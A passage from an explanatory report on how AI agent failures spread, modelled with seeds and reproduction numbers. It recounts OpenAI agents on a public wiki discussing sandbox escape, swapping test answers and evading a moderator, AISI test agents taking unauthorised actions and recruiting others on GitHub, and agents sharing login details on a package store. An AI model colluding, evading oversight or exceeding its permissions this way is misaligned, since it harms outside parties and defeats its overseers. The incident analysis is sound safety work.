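Other OpenAI agents were using DSEWiki, the German programming wiki, in the same months. Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers wrote the main report on this activity, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, and published their data. The agents left about 18,000 posts. They used 3,700 names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, TagTeam's copy of an Ars Technica article. That is about five posts per name, but not necessarily per agent, since one agent can use several names.

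The posting was uneven over time. In Willison's timeline, agents began posting links on 24 May and a moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Then, from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. The surge could mean that agents had learned of the site from one another, or that OpenAI had started a large batch of agents that week. Willison presumes that the activity stopped suddenly because OpenAI shut the agents down. OpenAI's launch records would settle both questions. An investigator who trusted the misdated database entries would miss that this episode overlapped with the internal boards.

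Once agents were on the wiki, they clearly influenced each other. They exchanged answers to test questions. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they warned each other and made backup copies under names beginning with Z.

It is unclear how so many of them arrived at one dormant wiki. The internal boards are easier to explain because every agent used the same store, while agents on the web had a vast number of sites to choose from. Wu and colleagues suggest a hidden channel between the agents, something common in their task materials, information already on the public web, or independent discovery. Willison adds that training may have built knowledge of the wiki into the model. That is possible only if the agents were in training, and The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* reports that the researchers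 couldn't determine whether they were.

Independent discovery is fairly plausible. While looking for traces of agents, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to name well-known sites that agents with restricted web access might be able to edit. The second wiki on its list was UseModWiki, which uses the same software as DSEWiki. OpenAI's agents had made test edits on UseModWiki on 11 May, 13 days before they succeeded on DSEWiki. This is only one informal query, but it suggests unconnected agents could easily think of the same software. It doesn't explain why they settled on DSEWiki in particular.

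The sites found later make repeated discovery somewhat more likely. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more sites after the first report. In a news story carried by Euronext, Von Arx said her group had credible evidence of agents on 23 more sites and warned that every estimate was incomplete. But one man hosts six of the affected wikis, including DSEWiki, so agents may have followed links from one to the next.

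The number of sites found depends heavily on how hard people looked. The count may also include too many wikis like the first one, since a volunteer would probably look there next. According to Fortune, these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the Hugging Face attackers, but the two groups may still have shared a model or some of its training.

The wiki's server logs might show how agents found the messages. A new agent whose first request went straight to a page of messages already had the address, while one that first worked through a list of wikis probably found the page by itself. OpenAI's transcripts would be better evidence, because they might record the agent's reasons.

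### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
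|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs weren't independent. AISI had given the agents open internet access, and one of them left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Sol would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time.

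Far fewer than nine of the Mythos runs may therefore have gone wrong independently. AISI says that most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained activity, but it doesn't say how many of the other runs had agents that had seen its messages. If six of the nine did, only three of the 43 Mythos runs would have gone wrong independently, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs, and chance could easily explain that difference.

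As in ExploitGym, some agents believed their task was impossible. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. This can't be the full explanation, since some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

The AISI incident is also evidence about whether OpenAI's training caused its agents' boards. An Anthropic agent, which had not been through that training, left messages for other agents too. But Anthropic may have trained its own models to collaborate. The agents could also have read about the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, four days before the AISI incident began. AISI doesn't mention any agent doing so, but it should be able to tell from its logs.

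### Verdicts on origin, adoption and decline

These verdicts apply to OpenAI's internal boards in July. The verdict on origin is the most likely to change, because it depends partly on a model that nobody outside OpenAI can test.

| Stage | Verdict | Confidence | Missing data that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | At least two agents started boards without copying old messages. Impossible tasks and the shared store were the main causes, and training probably helped. | High for the main board's founder, moderate for the first board's, and low for the role of training | Runs of the research model from before and after 12 May; the first founder's full transcript; what happened to the second store |
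| Adoption | The posted method caused most of the rise in the attack. A common problem and a mistaken belief made agents receptive to it. | High for the attack, but moderate for the board's growth, which partly followed new launches | The behaviour of agents that never saw the board; the number of agents running each hour, by model |
| Decline | Most participants stopped because something outside shut them down. Few chose to leave. | Fairly high, although nobody has identified what shut them down | OpenAI's record of why the runs ended; messages per running agent after the stop |

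## Stating the result and choosing a response

To work out how many cases a remedy would prevent, a vendor or retailer needs estimates of the number of seeds and of R, with the uncertainty in each. A finding that a failure "spread" or "came from the model" doesn't provide this number.

Suppose the refund failure eventually turns up at 50 retailers. File histories and logs show that 8 were seeds and 30 copied the trick from another retailer. The other 12 kept too few records to tell. A model based on dates and contacts suggests that 2 of the 12 were seeds, for a total of 10. The investigator could report the result like this:

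| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cases | 50 retailers, dated by first failure |
| Null model | Sessions × failure rate of each model version, using rates from customers with no link to the cluster. It predicts 9 cases without spread. |
| Seeds | 10 (range 8 to 20) |
| Reproduction number between retailers | 0.8 (range 0.4 to 1.1) |
| Cases that direct evidence leaves unassigned | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The range for seeds comes from treating all 12 unassigned cases as copies, then all 12 as seeds. The estimate of R is 40 copies divided by 50 cases, or 0.80. Its range is wide because chance affects how many copies 50 cases produce. Even with perfect records, 40 copies would be compatible with a true R of about 0.57 to 1.09, and the range would be wider if a few retailers caused most of the spread. Dropping the unassigned cases would give almost the same estimate (30/38, or 0.79) but hide much of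 the uncertainty.

The table should include the null model so that readers know which shared causes the investigator allowed for. Here the model's prediction of 9 cases is consistent with the estimate of 10 seeds. If it had predicted 30 cases, either the failure rates or the tracing would be wrong.

### Origin, adoption and persistence

An incident can involve a shared cause at one stage and spread at another, so the report should say which applies to origin, adoption and persistence separately. In the refund cluster, the model might produce the first false approval, the contractor's file might carry it to other retailers, and notes in the agents' memories might keep it going after someone corrects the file.

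The misuse of Grok on the social network X in early 2026 shows why a report may need to name both a shared cause and spread. After xAI added image editing in December 2025, users began asking the chatbot to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Elon Musk posted pictures it had made, including one of himself in a bikini. The new feature was a shared cause because it made the abuse possible for every user. Publicity and copied requests probably drove much of the adoption, although the totals include harmless images and don't show who copied whom.

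The abuse also persisted after X restricted the feature. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations from five weeks in February and March in which Grok made an image. About 3% produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, and such images appeared throughout the period.

For agents with memory, rolling back the model may not end an incident. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that recovery may also require restoring an earlier copy of the memory, and that some effects on outside systems cannot be undone.

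### Fewer seeds or less spread

When R is below one, each seed leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, so a remedy that halves the seeds is easy to compare with one that halves R.

| Starting point | Expected cases with no response | Seeds halved | R halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, R = 0.8 | 50 | 25 | About 17 |
| 10 seeds, R = 0.2 | 12.5 | 6.25 | About 11 |

At R = 0.8, each seed produces five cases on average, and halving R reduces that to 1.7. At R = 0.2, each seed produces only 1.25 cases on average, so there is little spread to prevent. Halving R and halving the number of seeds prevent the same number of cases when R = 2/3.

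In the report above, the range for R includes 2/3, so it is uncertain which remedy is better. Halving the seeds would leave 25 cases for any R below one. Halving R would leave about 14 cases if only 8 of the 50 were seeds, but about 29 if 20 were. Halving R is probably the better choice, but also the riskier one. Real remedies rarely halve anything exactly, so the investigator should repeat the calculation with the reduction each remedy can plausibly achieve.

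Above R = 1, the formula no longer applies, and removing seeds may only delay a large outbreak. If R is 1.5 and one case leads to the next after about five days, halving the seeds delays the outbreak by about 1.7 rounds of spread, or nine days. If each deployment can catch the failure only once and is equally likely to pass it to any other, a large outbreak will eventually reach about 58% of deployments, whether or not the seeds are halved.

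Having fewer seeds makes it more likely that every chain dies out early, but only slightly unless very few remain. In a simple model with R = 1.5, the chance is about 0.02% with ten seeds, 1% with five and 42% with one. Halving R to 0.75 would limit each seed's chain to four cases on average. Still, a nine-day delay is useful if the vendor can ship a fix in a week.

### What each remedy changes

A remedy can reduce the number of seeds, or it can reduce R by lowering contact or susceptibility.

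| Remedy | Seeds | Contact | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the model or roll it back | Fewer | No change | Perhaps lower |
| Isolate deployments or screen shared files | No change | Less | No change |
| Train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | Little change | No change | Lower |
| Use several models | Fewer only if the others fail less often | No change | Lower only if the others resist the exploit |

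Using several models is the least certain of these, because models from different vendors often fail on the same tasks. It does, though, reduce the chance that one bad update will affect every deployment on the same day.

In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) used six copies of Grok 4.3 to test the effect of contact. They gave one copy a false answer and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it.

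| Neighbours per agent | Average number that accepted the false answer | Share of exposed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | One-third |
| 4 | 1.33 | One-third |
| 5 | 1.67 | One-third |

Reducing the number of neighbours from four to two halved the new cases per seed. The researchers told each agent how reliable every source was, and the agents followed those figures in all 420 decisions, so the one-third share doesn't measure how gullible the model is.

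Cutting links also doesn't help if the same traffic moves to the links that remain. Niu and colleagues prove that if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, and all agents are equally susceptible, the number of contacts has no effect on R. Closing one of two refund forums may therefore achieve little if everyone moves to the other.

Links between agents also improve accuracy. In the researchers' simplest model, each agent is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. If agents accept two-thirds of the errors they receive, no network in their example can both reach that accuracy and keep R below one. This calculation assumes that agents make independent mistakes. Agents running the same AI model don't, so they gain less from extra links and would probably lose less by cutting them.

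The choice also depends on who can act. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls from those that interact across organisations, where no organisation's controls cover every agent. One retailer can stop using the contractor's file, but it can't remove the file from the other 49 or correct the vendor's model.

### The cost of each mistake

OpenAI made both possible mistakes before the July attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, its staff followed a security alert to an evaluation in which agents were using the package store as a message board. According to OpenAI, the responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents kept sharing commands and login details until the store went offline a week later.

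Wiping the store in early July was the opposite mistake. It closed the channel but left the model and the impossible tasks in place, and agents soon built a new board.

After discovering the attack, OpenAI ended the test and disabled the message areas. By 25 July, it had also stopped all training and use of the research model. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI acknowledges significant costs and delays to research in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

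For the refund agents, how much harm each mistake does depends mainly on R. If R is 0.2 and there are 10 seeds, closing every channel would still leave 10 of the expected 12.5 cases, and the retailers would lose the benefits of those channels. If R is 1.5 and the vendor needs 20 days to fix the model, waiting allows four five-day rounds of spread, and the fourth would bring about five times as many new cases as there were at the start.

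A retailer can reasonably close a channel before it is sure that a failure is spreading. Suppose freezing the contractor's file for two weeks would cost $5,000 in extra work, and would prevent $60,000 in false refunds if the file is carrying the trick. Freezing it is worthwhile if the chance that the file is carrying the trick is above 5,000/60,000, or about 8%.

### Before the answer is known

The first step is to save the logs, instruction files and agents' memories, because a rollback may overwrite them. The next is to limit the harm with a measure that works under either explanation. The retailers could require a person to confirm every refund above the limit with the named manager. An agent might still invent an approval, but the check would stop the refund and the log would record the attempt. The investigator could then keep counting failures without further harm to customers or retailers.

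Investigators can take simple, reversible measures while they continue their work, such as restoring an older instruction file. Screening tools are often quick to change too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system that runs new filters in "shadow" alongside the old ones, moves customers over gradually and can switch back at once. A shadow filter on shared files would show how often the suspect passage appeared in them before anyone blocked it.

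When the possible harm is severe, it is safer to stop the activity than to wait for the investigation to finish. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered any of its most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Using the response as a test

Most companies respond to incidents in ways that make it hard to learn which measure worked. In April 2025, OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o over two days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company changed the system prompt late on the following Sunday and on Monday began restoring the old model, a process that took about 24 hours. It gives no figures for the effect of either step, and the steps came so close together that it would be hard to separate their effects using user complaints.

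The measured effect of the restrictions on Grok is ambiguous. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January. New filters, the loss of non-paying users and fading interest could all have contributed. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images without a subscription, so comparable counts from the app would have helped show how much of the fall was due to the measures on X. The later figure of 3% can't substitute for those counts, because it measures something narrower.

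Causes are easier to identify when they are fixed on different dates. In early 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that they affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic reversed them on 7, 10 and 20 April. The change reversed on 10 April was a bug that made the tool forgetful. If it caused a particular kind of complaint, those complaints should have fallen after that date but not after the other two. To find the last fault, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that one instruction had lowered scores on a test by 3%.

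The refund investigator can plan such differences in advance. With human confirmation in place at every retailer, the investigator randomly divides the retailers into four groups. One gets the old model back, another gets a clean instruction file, a third gets both, and the fourth gets neither for a week. The fourth group shows whether failures would have fallen anyway.

| Change | If the model fails by itself | If the file alone causes the failure | If the failure needs both |
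|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old model | Failures fall | No change | Failures fall |
| Replace the file | No change | Failures fall | Failures fall |

The four groups would show that either replacing the file or restoring the old model reduces failures. Someone who only replaced the file might conclude from the drop in failures that the model was sound.

Spread between groups can distort the comparison. If a retailer with a clean file stops passing the trick to one still waiting for its own, both will improve and the remedy will look weaker than it is. The investigator should assign retailers that exchange files to the same group. An agent that saved the trick in its memory may also keep failing after it gets a clean file. The investigator should clear the memories in every group before the comparison starts, or wait long enough to see whether the saved notes still cause failures.

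The test also has to measure the right failure. Before release, OpenAI tried the flattering model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that batches from after a 12 April update had a better overall score than those from before it, but a critical failure rate 4.7 percentage points higher. For the refund agents, the test should count invented approvals per session, not measure customer satisfaction.

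Six retailers are too few for a convincing test. There are only 20 ways to choose three of them for a remedy, so even if those three stopped failing and the other three didn't, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. The vendor has many more customers and usually can't update them all at once. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an assistant whose developers released it to a small share of traffic, then expanded by region and language. Regions differ in many ways, so a random order would make a better test. If a rollback will take a day anyway, choosing the order at random and recording it adds almost no work.
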